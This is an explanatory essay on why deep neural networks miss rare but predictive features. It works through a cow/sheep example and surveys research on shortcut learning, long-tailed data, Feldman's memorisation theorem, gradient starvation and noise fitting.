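# Why Deep Networks Fail to Learn Rare but Useful Features

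## Features, frequency and kinds of hard example

A deep neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable weights, arranged in layers that each compute on the output of the layer before. Training means running labelled examples through the network and adjusting the weights until its answers match the labels. Trained networks reliably learn properties that most of the examples share. They often fail to learn properties that are just as informative but appear in few examples, so they make mistakes on inputs where such a property is the only clue. Researchers have offered several explanations, and they disagree about the cause and therefore about how to fix it. The explanations are hard to follow partly because researchers use "rare", "hard", "noisy" and even "feature" in more than one sense.

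### Ten thousand pictures

Suppose a network has to tell cows from sheep, and the training set has 5,000 pictures of each. Of the cows, 4,950 are brown and 50 are black. All the sheep are white.

A *feature* is a property of the input that a network can detect and use. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, define it as the result of applying a function to the input. For example, a feature might be 1 if a picture contains brown hide and 0 if it does not. A network's *representation* is the set of activations from which its last layer computes the answer. Researchers often model a feature as a direction in the space of those activations.

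Assume, to keep the arithmetic small, that the earlier layers already detect the three hide colours. The last layer then multiplies each detected colour *h* by a weight *w* and adds up the results:

z = w_brown·h_brown + w_black·h_black + w_white·h_white

The total z is the *logit*, a raw score that can be any number. The formula p = 1/(1 + e^−z) converts it into a probability of "cow". A logit of 0 gives 0.5, a logit of 2 gives 0.88, and a logit of −2 gives 0.12. (With more than two classes there is one logit per class, and the softmax function divides the exponential of each by the sum of them all.)

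The *loss* measures how wrong the answer is. For a picture of a cow, the usual loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to "cow". This is 0.13 when p is 0.88 and 2.13 when p is 0.12. The goal of training is to make the average loss over all 10,000 pictures small. Each *gradient step* computes how the average loss changes with each weight, then moves every weight a short way in the direction that lowers the loss. Here the slope of the average loss with respect to a weight is the average of (p − y)·h, where y is 1 for a cow and 0 for a sheep.

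If all the weights start at zero, every picture gets p = 0.5. The slope for brown is 4,950 × (−0.5)/10,000 = −0.2475, and the slope for black is 50 × (−0.5)/10,000 = −0.0025. The first step therefore moves the brown weight 99 times as far as the black one. A network that called all 50 black cows sheep but classified every other picture correctly would still be right on 99.5% of the pictures, so the failure would be easy to miss in the overall score.

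### Four properties of a feature

*Frequency* is the share of training examples that contain the feature, which is 49.5% for brown hide and 0.5% for black. *Predictivity* is how reliably the feature indicates the label. *Strength* is how much the feature changes the input, and *complexity* is how complicated a computation the network needs to detect it.

In the cow pictures, we can easily vary one of these properties while keeping the others fixed. Brown and black hide differ only in frequency, since each occurs only on cows and is a plain patch of colour. If we recolour 25 of the black cows brown and 25 of the sheep black, black hide still appears in 50 pictures and is just as visible, but it no longer helps distinguish cows from sheep. If we instead keep the original colours and move the camera back until each black cow covers a tenth as many pixels, only strength changes. To vary complexity,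 we can remove the black hides and give those 50 cows an odd number of spots and every other animal an even number. The clue is as frequent and reliable as before, and each spot is easy to see, but finding the clue now requires counting.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) defines a feature's predictivity as the probability that its sign matches the label across the whole dataset. That works for the paper's synthetic data, where every example has some value of every feature. For a feature that is usually absent, this definition would mix predictivity with frequency. For example, the rule "black means cow, anything else means sheep" gets only 50.5% of the pictures right, even though every black animal in them is a cow. A rare feature therefore counts as useful here if it predicts the label well *when present*.

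Lampinen, Chan and Hermann also varied frequency and difficulty separately, by training small networks on strings of 32 binary inputs. An easy feature was the value of a single input, and a hard one was whether the sum of four inputs was odd. In one experiment, the networks had to report two easy and two hard features. One feature of each kind was present in 50% of the data and the other in 10%. The networks learned all four perfectly, but the rarer features accounted for less of the variation in the representation than common features of equal difficulty. If a feature accounts for little of this variation, that is therefore only weak evidence that the network failed to learn it.

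Hermann and colleagues contrast a feature's predictivity with its *availability*, or how easily a network can extract it. In their images, the colours of a large circle and a smaller square each partly predicted the label. ResNet-18, a standard image network, relied on the circle more than an ideal classifier would have, even when the square predicted the label more reliably.

Their definition of availability covers both strength and complexity, but other researchers group the properties differently. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) multiplies frequency by strength to get a feature's "utility". It defines a task's complexity as the number of separate directions needed to solve it, which differs from the difficulty of computing whether a sum is odd or even. The properties also become correlated when researchers measure them in a trained network instead of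 setting them by hand. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), the measured availability of a misleading label rose as its correlation with the true label rose. Experimenters can therefore vary the four properties separately, but may not be able to distinguish them by observing a trained network.

### Rare features, rare classes, rare subpopulations and shortcuts

If the training set also contained 50 goats, labelled "goat", goats would be a *rare class*, and counting the labels would reveal the imbalance. Black cows are a rare *subpopulation*, a group of similar examples within a class. They are harder to notice because their class is large.

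Paterson, Calinescu and Picardi (2019), in *Detection and Mitigation of Rare Subclasses in Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, looked in two familiar datasets for such groups, which don't show up in label counts. In the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, 377 of the 5,842 fours (6%) had a closed, triangular top, and 802 of the 6,265 sevens (13%) had a bar through the stem. In a collection of cat and dog photographs, they estimated that under 10% of the cats were light-coloured.

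An example with a rare feature need not belong to a rare subpopulation. Suppose 50 of the brown cows wear a yellow ear tag. The tag is rare and perfectly predictive, but a network that misses it loses no accuracy, because it can already identify these cows by their brown hide. Conversely, if sheep often stand on sand and cows hardly ever do, a brown cow on sand belongs to a rare subpopulation because its combination of features is unusual, even though none of the features is rare.

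A *shortcut* is roughly the opposite of a useful rare feature. It is common, but it predicts the label only in the training data and in other data collected the same way. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gave the standard account of shortcuts. In the paper's example, nearly all the cows in the training pictures stand on grass, so the network relies on grass to predict "cow" and fails to recognize a cow on a beach.

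"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" classifies decision rules by which data they work on. Rules that rely on uninformative features fail even on the training data. Overfitting rules work on the training data but fail on new data of the same kind. Shortcuts work on both but fail on systematically different data, where the intended rule still works. The paper's toy experiment trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network learned the positions, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved.

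Brown hide is hard to classify under this scheme. The rule "brown means cow" is nearly perfect on pictures from the same farms and useless on a black herd. Whether this rule is a shortcut depends on which cows the network is supposed to recognise, and Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution depends on the observer. In cases like this one, "the network took a shortcut" and "the network missed a rare feature" can describe the same mistake.

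### Kinds of hard example

An *atypical example* is a correctly labelled example that lacks the common features of its class, such as a black cow. A *mislabelled example* has the wrong label, such as a brown cow labelled "sheep". A *corrupted example* has the right label but a degraded input, such as a brown cow behind heavy static. A *noisy example* is either mislabelled or corrupted.

*A Tale Of Two Long Tails* (D'souza, Nussbaum and colleagues, 2021) separates atypical examples from noisy ones by whether more data would reduce the errors on them. For example, more pictures of black cows would reduce the errors on black cows, but no amount of extra data would make a labeling mistake predictable.

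The network's own confidence does not reliably separate atypical examples from mislabelled ones. D'souza and colleagues built versions of two small-image datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, in which 60% of the examples were typical, 20% were atypical and 20% had shuffled labels. They then ranked the examples by the probability that the network gave to the stated label. In plain training, the atypical and mislabelled examples overlapped more and more, until the ranking no longer separated them. Adding flipped and cropped copies of the images separated them better. The test included only label noise, so it does not show whether confidence can separate atypical examples from corrupted inputs. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) criticise much of the theory for similarly treating noise as a subset of the atypical, although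 the network should learn more from an atypical example such as the black cow and less from a wrong label.

An *out-of-distribution feature* appears in test inputs but was absent from the training data, or never varied or mattered there. In *Dissecting Sample Hardness*, Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar (2024) say that the process that produced the training data yields atypical inputs with a small but positive probability, and out-of-distribution inputs with probability zero. They count blurred or pixelated images as "near" out-of-distribution, while D'souza and colleagues would call them noisy. Both labels can be right. If a hundred training pictures are blurred, those pictures are corrupted examples and blur is a rare feature of the data. If none are, a blurred test picture is corrupted and also contains a feature absent from the training data.

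Some cases strain the definitions further.

A training set might contain only one photograph of a striped cow, which happens to have a scratch across it. The picture is a *singleton*, the only training example from its subpopulation. The stripes are a rare feature, because striped cows recur outside the training set. The scratch does not recur, so it is *example-specific noise*, an accidental detail of one example. Nothing in the training set distinguishes the two, since each appears once with the label "cow". Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, makes the same point about subpopulations, that we cannot tell from a single sample whether its group is merely uncommon or so rare that it will practically never appear again. A network can also classify the striped cow correctly without having learned stripes. In the mathematical model of *Provable Benefit of Cutout and CutMix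 for Feature Learning* (2024), a network classifies its rarest training examples correctly by fitting their noise, having learned almost nothing of their features. This is a case of what the literature calls label memorisation.

A feature can appear in every example and still provide no training signal. All 10,000 pictures show daylight, half with cows and half with sheep, so daylight doesn't help the network tell the two animals apart. Because daylight never varies, training also gives no information about what darkness changes. By the definition above, daylight is an out-of-distribution feature as soon as someone tests the network at night.

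A black cow labelled "sheep" counts as mislabelled, not atypical, under these definitions. How much harm it does depends on the other examples in the set. The error stands out among 49 correctly labelled black cows, but if the set contains no other black animals, the wrong label is the only evidence of how to classify them.

### Long tails

Rare features can matter because, taken together, they are often common. Under Zipf's law, the i-th most frequent item in a collection has a frequency proportional to 1/i, so the second item is half as frequent as the first and the thousandth is one thousandth as frequent. English words roughly follow this law. About 100 words make up half of printed text, and all the others make up the other half. A distribution of this shape has a *long tail* of many items that each make up a negligible share of the total but together make up a large one.

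Feldman works out a case with 50,000 kinds of item and 50,000 draws. The most frequent kind accounts for almost 9% of the draws, while the kind at rank 25,000 is expected to appear about 0.2 times. Roughly 17% of the draws are of a kind that appears exactly once. The same calculation gives about a 17% chance that the next draw is of a kind not yet seen.

The image datasets whose contents have been counted show a similar pattern. Feldman cites annotations of the SUN collection of scenes, in which the number of examples per object class has a long tail. Within the classes "bus" and "person", the patterns of which parts are visible also have a long tail. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) searched the captions and images of large web datasets for 4,029 concepts and found that over two thirds of them occurred at almost negligible frequency. Concept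 frequencies in four of the datasets, which ranged from 3 million to 400 million image-text pairs, had pairwise correlations between 0.63 and 0.97. This suggests that the tail comes from the web and not from how any one group filtered its data.

Deliberately balancing a dataset does not remove the imbalance. *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models* (Parashar, Lin and colleagues, 2024) examines a dataset whose makers collected images for 500,000 search phrases, with a cap of 20,000 images per phrase. Over half of the phrases returned fewer than 50 images.

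These are counts of named concepts, which people chose from the test sets available to them, and a concept is not a feature in the sense used here. The night snake, for example, is a rare concept in the web data that Parashar and colleagues counted, but it presumably shares features such as scales and coils with every other snake. The counts make it very likely that feature frequencies also have a long tail, but they do not measure those frequencies.

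### The rival explanations

Why, then, would a network miss the black cows?

- **Too few examples.** A handful of pictures may not hold enough evidence to tell a real feature from an accident, whatever the learner.
- **Gradient descent.** The evidence is there, but gradient steps go mostly to common features, and learning on a second feature slows once another has reduced the loss on the same examples (*gradient starvation*).
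- **Limited capacity.** A layer has room for only so many features, and the common ones fill it.
- **No training signal.** The feature never appeared, varied or mattered in training, so no weight ever moved because of it; the familiarity hypothesis, on which networks register a new object mainly by the familiar features it lacks, belongs here.

Adding 5,000 more black cows would help under any of the first three accounts, so that experiment does little to distinguish them. Keeping the 10,000 pictures and changing something else is more informative. If a different training procedure lets the network recognize the black cows, the data already contained the necessary evidence. If only a wider network recognizes them, limited capacity is the more likely cause. One can also inspect the trained network. If its activations represent black hide but its last layer doesn't use that information, the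 network has learned the feature, and the explanation must address why it goes unused. More than one account may hold at once. Huang and colleagues attribute the failures of small networks both to insufficient width and to gradient updates for common tasks, which overwrite what the network learned from rare ones.

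## The case that rare features have too few examples

A network cannot learn a feature that never appears in its training data, and random sampling leaves out some rare features. This explanation applies to every learner, whatever its size or training method.

### What a random sample misses

Suppose a subpopulation has frequency p and the training set consists of n random draws. Each draw misses the subpopulation with probability 1 − p, so all n miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability of drawing exactly one example is np(1 − p)^(n−1). At p = 1/n, both probabilities are about 1/e, or 37%, which leaves 26% for two or more examples. For a 95% chance of at least one example, n has to be about 3/p.

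With 10,000 pictures, 1/n is one in ten thousand. If striped cows are that rare, more than a third of training sets this size contain none, and about another third contain only one. Black cows have a frequency of 0.5%, so the chance of drawing none is below one in 10^21, and the training set has 50. Sampling can therefore explain why a network fails on striped cows, but for black cows one would have to argue that 50 pictures are too few to learn from.

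### Feldman's theorem

A single subpopulation of frequency 1/n hardly affects the overall error, but thousands of them can affect it a great deal, and Feldman calculated how much. He models the data as a mixture of N subpopulations with long-tailed frequencies, where each subpopulation has one label. The learner may know the list of frequencies, but not which frequency belongs to which subpopulation.

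The argument depends on three more premises. First, the learner cannot infer a new subpopulation's label from the labels of the others. Second, the learner cannot tell from one example whether its subpopulation is common enough to matter or is a worthless outlier. Third, fitting an example improves predictions on the rest of its subpopulation, which Feldman calls *coupling*. In the basic version of the model, all members of a subpopulation are identical, so coupling holds automatically.

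The theorem, in the case of singletons, is

expected error ≥ optimum + τ_1 × (expected number of singletons the learner gets wrong)

where the optimum is the lowest error that any learner could reach from the same data, and

τ_1 = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)]

Here α is the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation, and α(1 − α)^(n−1) is the probability that one particular draw comes from that subpopulation and the other n − 1 do not. Dividing the two averages therefore gives τ_1, the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once. This is also the chance that the next example comes from that subpopulation.

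The proof sorts the errors on new examples by how often their subpopulation appeared in training. If it never appeared, no learner can do better than guess the most likely label, and the errors from those guesses make up the entire optimal error. If it appeared once and the learner gets that training example wrong, the learner's expected error rises by τ_1. The full theorem has similar terms for subpopulations that appeared more than once. If all the labels are correct, the best strategy is to fit every training example and guess on subpopulations that never appeared.

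Feldman's numerical example uses the Zipf case from the previous section (N = n = 50,000, about 17% singletons), with ten equally common classes. Each unfitted singleton adds about 0.47/n to the error. He estimates that a learner that doesn't fit them has an error about 7 percentage points above the optimum of about 15%.

There are about 0.17 × 50,000 = 8,500 singletons, and their subpopulations supply 8,500 × 0.47/50,000 = 8% of new examples. A learner that guesses among ten classes on these examples is right a tenth of the time, so its guesses make it wrong on 0.9 × 8% = 7.2% of all new examples. The optimal error is calculated the same way. Subpopulations absent from training supply 17% of new examples, so the optimal error is 0.9 × 17% = 15.3%.

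| Times the subpopulation appeared in training | Share of new examples | Errors if the learner fits singletons | Errors if it guesses on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 17% | 15.3% | 15.3% |
| Once | 8% | 0 | 7.2% |
| Twice or more | 75% | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100% | 15.3% | 22.5% |

With two classes, a guess is right half the time, and the same arithmetic gives 4% on top of 8.5%. These figures are also Feldman's.

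The 15.3% error comes from a shortage of examples, and no training method could remove it. The 7.2% error occurs because the learner didn't use examples it had.

### The memorisation score

To say when fitting an example counts as memorising it, Feldman compares training with and without that example:

mem = P(network gives x the label y, when trained with the example (x, y)) − P(the same, when trained without it)

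The probabilities are over the randomness of training. Suppose 95 out of 100 networks trained with the striped cow classify it as a cow, and only 30 out of 100 do when it is left out. The score is 0.65, and Feldman would call the label memorised, since he suggests a threshold of about 0.5. A black cow would score near zero if the other 49 black cows were enough for the network to learn about black hide. The average score over a training set is practically equal to the gap between training and test accuracy.

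Computing the score directly requires retraining the network for every example. *SoK* (Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis, 2023) describes an estimate that needs less compute because it leaves out many random examples at once, but it still takes hundreds or thousands of training runs on a large dataset.

By definition, a learner that fits a label it could not have predicted has memorised it, so limiting memorisation should reduce accuracy. Feldman cites experiments with differentially private training, which limits how much any one example can change the trained network. Accuracy fell from 99.2% to 98% on MNIST and from 92.8% to 82.7% on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. These results agree with the theory, but privacy methods also make ordinary learning harder, and Feldman expects better techniques to close some of the gap.

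The score reveals little about *how* the network fits the example. It tests the prediction only on that photograph, so it would be 0.65 whether the network had learned stripes or the scratch across the photograph. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) compares the score, on CIFAR-100, with how accurately a network can reproduce random labels attached to the images. The two measures did not correlate. The paper argues that Feldman's score in effect measures generalisation, while random labels measure only storage.

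### Storing the whole example

Classifying a rare subpopulation from one example may require storing much more than a label. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2021) studies examples made of d bits. Each subpopulation has fixed values at its own small set of positions, and these are the feature. The bits at all other positions are random noise specific to each example. The learner has to identify the subpopulation of a new example.

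If d = 10,000 and each subpopulation has 500 fixed positions, two examples from the same subpopulation agree on about 5,250 positions, which are the 500 fixed ones and, by chance, about half of the other 9,500. Unrelated examples agree on about 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50. A learner that has stored the singleton can therefore recognise other examples from the same subpopulation. But it cannot tell which 500 positions matter, so it cannot separate the feature from the noise. If it drops half the positions at random, the gap in agreement between related and unrelated examples shrinks from five standard deviations to about three and a half.

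Brown and colleagues prove that any learner close enough to the optimum on such a problem must store on the order of nd bits about its training set, a constant fraction of all the data. Most of this stored information is irrelevant to the task. They also trained neural networks and logistic regression on such synthetic data and, by querying the trained models, recovered over 97% of the singletons' bits on average. A model can evidently be accurate on a rare subpopulation without having separated the subpopulation's feature from the noise.

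More examples make the separation possible, because any position where two members of a subpopulation differ cannot be part of its feature. After k examples, 500 + 9,500/2^(k−1) positions are still candidates, which is 5,250 after two examples, about 1,090 after five and about 520 after ten.

Li and colleagues doubted whether the result of Brown and colleagues extends to groups with more than one training example. In *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025) show that it does, in a weaker form. For the fixed-position problem, the irrelevant information that an accurate learner must store falls roughly as d/2^(2k), where k is the number of examples from the group. If each group is a Gaussian cloud around its own centre, this amount falls more slowly, as d/k.

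These problems give some idea of whether 50 black cows are enough. With fixed positions, ten examples nearly isolate the feature. Even complicated features need few examples. The hard feature used by Lampinen and colleagues is whether the sum of 4 out of 32 inputs is odd. There are 35,960 ways to choose four inputs, and each wrong choice gives the right answer on a random example half the time. After 20 examples, the expected number of wrong choices that still fit all the data is 0.03, so a learner able to check every choice would need no more than 20 examples.

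Both calculations assume that the learner knows what kind of feature to look for. A network starts with a much wider range of possibilities, so it may need more examples. But 50 examples of a plain patch of colour would be too few only if the network needed far more than calculated.

### How well the premises hold

How much error a model adds by not fitting singletons depends on the total weight of the subpopulations with frequencies near 1/n, which counts of named concepts do not measure. A long tail is neither necessary nor sufficient for that error to be large. Brown and colleagues give the case of n equally common subpopulations and n examples, which has no tail. About 37% of the examples are singletons, and each one left unfitted adds 1/n to the error. Conversely, Feldman proves that if practically no subpopulation has a frequency near 1/n, ignoring singletons can add almost nothing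 to the error even when they are plentiful, because nearly all of them come from subpopulations that will never turn up again.

How much ignoring singletons increases error also depends on n. Feldman calculates the error for a ten-class Zipf problem with 5,000 subpopulations. With 10,000 examples, the optimum error is 11.3%, and capping the memorisation score at one half adds 3.5%. With 50,000 examples, the optimum error is 1.8%, and the cap adds 1.5%.

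The premise that nobody could infer a new subpopulation's label is too strong for animals. A network that has learned the shape of a cow may correctly classify a cow of a colour it has never seen. The inequality still holds, because Feldman proves it for any distribution of labels. But when labels can be inferred, the optimum error is lower than in his example, and the network can fit many singletons without memorising them. Brown and colleagues also call their assumption of independent subpopulations a significant simplification for images and language. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (Zhou, Ma and Ge, 2025) proves for a linear model that, when rare examples share features, a learner can combine features it has seen once each.

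Arbitrary facts fit the premise much better, because one person's birthday says nothing about another's. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, apply the sampling argument to language models that have finished only their initial training on text. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, such a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The singletons matter here as a sign of what the sample missed. By a result known as the Good–Turing estimate, the share of draws that appear exactly once is a good estimate of the total frequency of everything that did not appear. (This is why 17% came up twice in the Zipf example.)

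The bound holds only if the model's probabilities are calibrated, meaning roughly that they match how often its answers are right, so it doesn't apply to a model that always answers "I don't know". It also includes a correction term, which is 12 percentage points for a million training examples and 1.5 for a hundred million. The bound is therefore useful only for very large datasets, like those used to train language models.

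Another example from Brown and colleagues shows most clearly that a learner cannot tell useful singletons from useless ones. Half of all draws come from about n subpopulations with frequency 1/(2n) each. The other half come from about 2^n subpopulations, each so rare that it is unlikely to be drawn twice. The training set then contains about 0.3n useful singletons and 0.5n useless ones. A learner that ignores every singleton loses what it could have learned about 15% of new examples. To avoid this, it has to fit the useless ones as well.

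The same reasoning also applies when some labels are wrong. Feldman multiplies the error added by not fitting a singleton by the difference between the probability that its given label is correct and the probability of the next most likely label. If a tenth of the labels were replaced at random, that difference would still be at least 0.9, so the learner should fit singletons even though some are mislabelled. The reasoning does not apply to a mislabelled black cow among 49 correctly labelled ones.

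Li and colleagues object that the argument depends on a low noise rate and on singletons that look alike. They describe diagnostics for separating valid rare examples from outliers, such as measuring how much separately trained networks disagree about an example. If these diagnostics work, a learner would have some evidence about which singletons to skip, which would weaken the case for fitting them all.

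### What coupling assumes

Almost no picture occurs twice in real image data, so a network's prediction on a training picture has no direct effect on its error on new pictures. Feldman points out that one could change the network's answers on only the training pictures without changing its accuracy on new ones. Fitting an example matters only if it also changes the predictions on similar inputs, and under the coupling premise, it does.

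He measures coupling with a number λ between 0 and 1. When a training example is the only one from its subpopulation, the distribution of the network's predictions on it may differ by at most 1 − λ from the distribution on a random member of the same subpopulation. The two distributions are identical at λ = 1 and can be completely unrelated at λ = 0. The theorem then holds with τ_1 multiplied by λ, so at λ = 0.5 the 7.2% in the Zipf example becomes 3.6%.

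Coupling holds for a nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training example, provided each subpopulation is a tight cluster far from the others. Feldman also proves it for certain linear classifiers when different subpopulations point in nearly perpendicular directions. In his example with randomly placed clusters, about n² dimensions are enough for n examples, or 2.5 billion dimensions for 50,000 examples, although fewer may do. For deep networks he has only an analogy, that their last layer behaves in some ways like these simpler methods. Feldman and Zhang (2020) later looked for coupling in real image datasets and found pairs of similar training and test pictures that fit the theory.

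The main objection to using this theory to explain missing features is that a network can fit a rare example without learning the rare feature. The theorem shows why a learner *should* fit rare examples, but coupling assumes that the fitted network has learned the feature at least well enough to classify other members of the subpopulation. If a network fits the striped cow by recognizing its scratch, λ is close to zero, and so is the benefit of fitting.

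Feldman notes that deep networks typically reach 95–100% accuracy on their training data, but often only 50–80% on test data. If coupling were strong, a network that fitted its training set would correctly classify new examples from nearly every subpopulation in it, and its remaining errors would fall almost entirely on subpopulations it had never seen. Only more data or better inference from other subpopulations would then help. One can therefore test the sampling explanation by checking which subpopulations the errors fall on. If a network fits all 50 black cows in its training set but still classifies new black cows as sheep, a lack of examples is unlikely to be the reason, and the next thing to examine is how gradient descent fitted those 50.

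## The case that gradient descent favours common features

Gradient descent can miss a rare feature in two ways, even when the training set has enough examples of it. In the cow pictures, the 50 yellow ear tags always appear with brown hide. Once the network recognises brown hide, the loss on those pictures is small, and little gradient remains for learning the tag. The 50 black cows have no brown hide, so the loss on their pictures stays high until the network fits them in some other way. It could do so by learning black hide or by fitting accidental details of each picture, and gradient descent may fit the details first.

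### Rare features that accompany common ones

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues analysed cases like the ear tag in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) and called the effect *gradient starvation*. Their network has one hidden layer, and in the simplest version a single hidden unit responds to cows. If that unit has input weights w and output weight v, the logit for a cow picture x is v·(w·x).

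Suppose every cow has the common feature, a share λ of cows also has the rare one, and no sheep has either. (This λ has nothing to do with Feldman's coupling number.) Let α and β be the amounts of the common and the rare feature in w, with both feature vectors of length one. The logit is then vα for a cow with only the common feature, v(α + β) for a cow with both, and vβ for an input with only the rare one. During training, α and β grow at the rates

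α′ = λ·v/(1 + e^(v(α+β))) + (1 − λ)·v/(1 + e^(vα))

β′ = λ·v/(1 + e^(v(α+β)))

The fraction 1/(1 + e^logit) equals 1 − p, the network's remaining error on a picture. Each feature therefore grows in proportion to the remaining error on the pictures that contain it.

Two factors slow the growth of β. The first is λ, which reflects the feature's rarity. By itself, λ would only make the rare feature take 1/λ times as long to learn, or ten times as long at λ = 0.1. The second is the α in the denominator of β′, which causes the starvation. At the start of training, the logits are near zero and the remaining error is 0.5. When the common feature's logit reaches 4.6, the network is 99% confident and the remaining error is at most 0.01. For the same v, the rare feature then grows at most a fiftieth as fast as it did at the start.

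Since β is positive, replacing e^(vα) with the larger e^(v(α+β)) in the formula for α′ can only lower the result. The two terms then add up to v/(1 + e^(v(α+β))), which is β′/λ. Hence α′ ≥ β′/λ, so the rare feature grows at most λ times as fast as the common one. If it also starts at most λ times as large, then β ≤ λα throughout training.

Now suppose that training stops when the network gives every cow a probability of at least 1 − δ. Cows with only the common feature are the last to get there, so at that moment vα = log((1 − δ)/δ). The rare feature's logit vβ is at most λ times this, and the network's confidence on an input with only the rare feature is

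P ≤ 1/(1 + exp(−λ log((1 − δ)/δ)))

| Share of the class with the rare feature (λ) | Highest confidence on the rare feature alone, stopping at 99% | Stopping at 99.99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 91% | 99% |
| 0.2 | 71% | 86% |
| 0.1 | 61% | 72% |
| 0.01 | 51% | 52% |

The ear tag appears on about 1% of the cows, so it belongs in the last row. These figures are confidences, not accuracies. A network that is 51% confident still outputs "cow", so it would classify a tagged animal correctly if nothing else in the picture counted against that answer. But the tag adds at most 0.05 to the logit, and a little white in the picture would easily outweigh that.

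The theorem describes a delay in learning the rare feature. Learning never stops completely, because β′ never reaches zero. To be 90% confident on the rare feature alone, the network needs vβ = log 9, or about 2.2. With λ = 0.1, the common feature's logit then has to be at least 22, which means a remaining error of about 3 in 10 billion on pictures that contain it. For a class made up of one repeated picture, Tachet des Combes and colleagues derive the training time needed to reach a logit u, and for large u it grows roughly as e^u/u. Reaching 22 therefore takes several million times as long as reaching 4.6. The logit actually needed is higher than 22. As β grows, pictures with both features have less remaining error than pictures with the common feature alone, so the rare feature falls further behind than the bound requires.

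The delay can become permanent with a different loss, such as the *hinge loss*, which is zero for a picture of a cow once the logit passes 1. If brown hide alone pushes the logit past 1, the picture contributes no gradient, so the weight on the ear tag stops growing.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues assume that pictures of the same class resemble each other more than pictures of different classes do, and that each hidden unit responds to only one class from the start. They call the first assumption very strong and say it bypasses much of what happens in deep learning. In the theorem, training only has to set the weights of two features that are already easy to tell apart, whereas a real network also has to learn to detect them. An appendix drops the condition that β starts at most λ times as large as α. This adds to the bound a term that is small if the initial weights are small.

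### The brightened dogs

Tachet des Combes and colleagues also looked for starvation in photographs of 12,500 cats and 12,500 dogs. They rescaled the pixel values to between 0 and 127 in every cat picture and between 128 and 255 in every dog picture. A standard image network similar to VGG16 then classified all the altered training and test pictures correctly. On unaltered test pictures it scored 43.2%, which is worse than guessing.

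They concluded that brightness, as the most frequent feature, had kept the network from learning the others, such as whiskers and the way edges combine into the shape of an animal. But the experiment cannot show that frequency was the reason. Besides being in every picture, brightness was strong, because it affected every pixel, and simple, because the network could detect it just by averaging the pixels. It also predicted the label perfectly. The competing features may not have been rare either, since every dog picture contains a dog. One could test the effect of frequency by brightening only a tenth of the dogs and comparing the result with brightening all of them by a tenth as much.

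The 43.2% also does not show how much the network had learned about shape. Unaltered photographs vary in brightness for reasons unrelated to the animal, and a strong response to brightness could outweigh a weaker response to shape.

### Rare features that appear alone

Gradient starvation does not explain why a network would miss the black cows. In the three-colour network of the first section, the slope for the black weight was −0.0025 at the start. After the network has fitted all the brown cows, it still gives every black cow a probability of 0.5, so the slope is still −0.0025. The network therefore still learns black hide, but more slowly. It would miss black hide only if something else reduced the loss on the 50 pictures of black cows.

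Zou, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Mixup for Feature Learning*, propose that example-specific noise keeps networks from learning rare features. They suggest brown cows as an example of a common feature and black cows as an example of a rare one. Their remedy is Mixup, which trains a network on blends of two examples.

Each example in the model is a set of patches, like a photograph cut into tiles. One patch contains a feature that identifies the class. This is the class's rare feature with probability ρ and its common feature otherwise. A few other patches contain a very faint copy of a common feature, taken at random from either class, like a trace of white wool at the edge of a cow picture. The remaining patches contain random noise that differs between examples.

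The network multiplies each patch by the weights of each hidden unit, squares the results and adds them up. Because of the squaring, the gradient for a direction is proportional to how strongly the unit already responds to that direction. Responses therefore grow like money at compound interest. While the loss on the relevant examples is still high, the growth rate is roughly

(number of examples that contain the direction) × (its squared length) / n

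Zou and colleagues give all features length one, set ρ to n^(−3/4), and give the noise vectors a squared length of about √n. With n = 10,000 and constants ignored, the growth rates are as follows.

| Direction | Examples that contain it | Squared length | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common feature | about 10,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Noise in one example | 1 | 100 | 0.01 |
| Rare feature | about 10 | 1 | 0.001 |

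The proof divides training into three phases. In phase 1, the network's response to the common features grows until the network fits the examples that contain them. If that response grows 10,000-fold, the response to noise grows by about 10% in the same time, and the response to the rare feature grows by about 1%.

In phase 2, the loss is still high on the ten or so rare examples, so the rare feature and the noise in those examples both get their full gradient. But the noise responses start larger, because the noise vectors are longer, and their growth rate is ten times as high. By the time they have grown 10,000-fold, the rare feature's response has grown only about 2.5-fold, so the network fits each rare example by its noise.

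In phase 3, the loss and gradients shrink towards zero on all examples. The network keeps what it has learned, and its response to the rare feature stays near its random starting value.

A new black cow does not contain the noise that the network has fitted, so the network relies on the faint copies of common features, which favour the wrong class about half the time. Zou and colleagues prove that the test error is at least ρ/2.01 throughout training. This means that the network does about as well as chance on new examples with the rare feature, even though it fits all such examples in training, so there is almost no coupling in Feldman's sense.

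A lack of examples cannot explain this failure. The rare feature's patch is identical in all ten examples that contain it, while the noise patches never repeat. A learner that searched for repeated patches could find the rare feature after two examples.

As with the ear tag, the gradient for black hide eventually vanishes because something else has reduced the loss, but here the cause is noise rather than the common features. Removing all the brown cows would change n, which would change the growth rates of black hide and the noise vectors by the same factor. If the noise vectors kept their length, they would therefore still grow faster than black hide.

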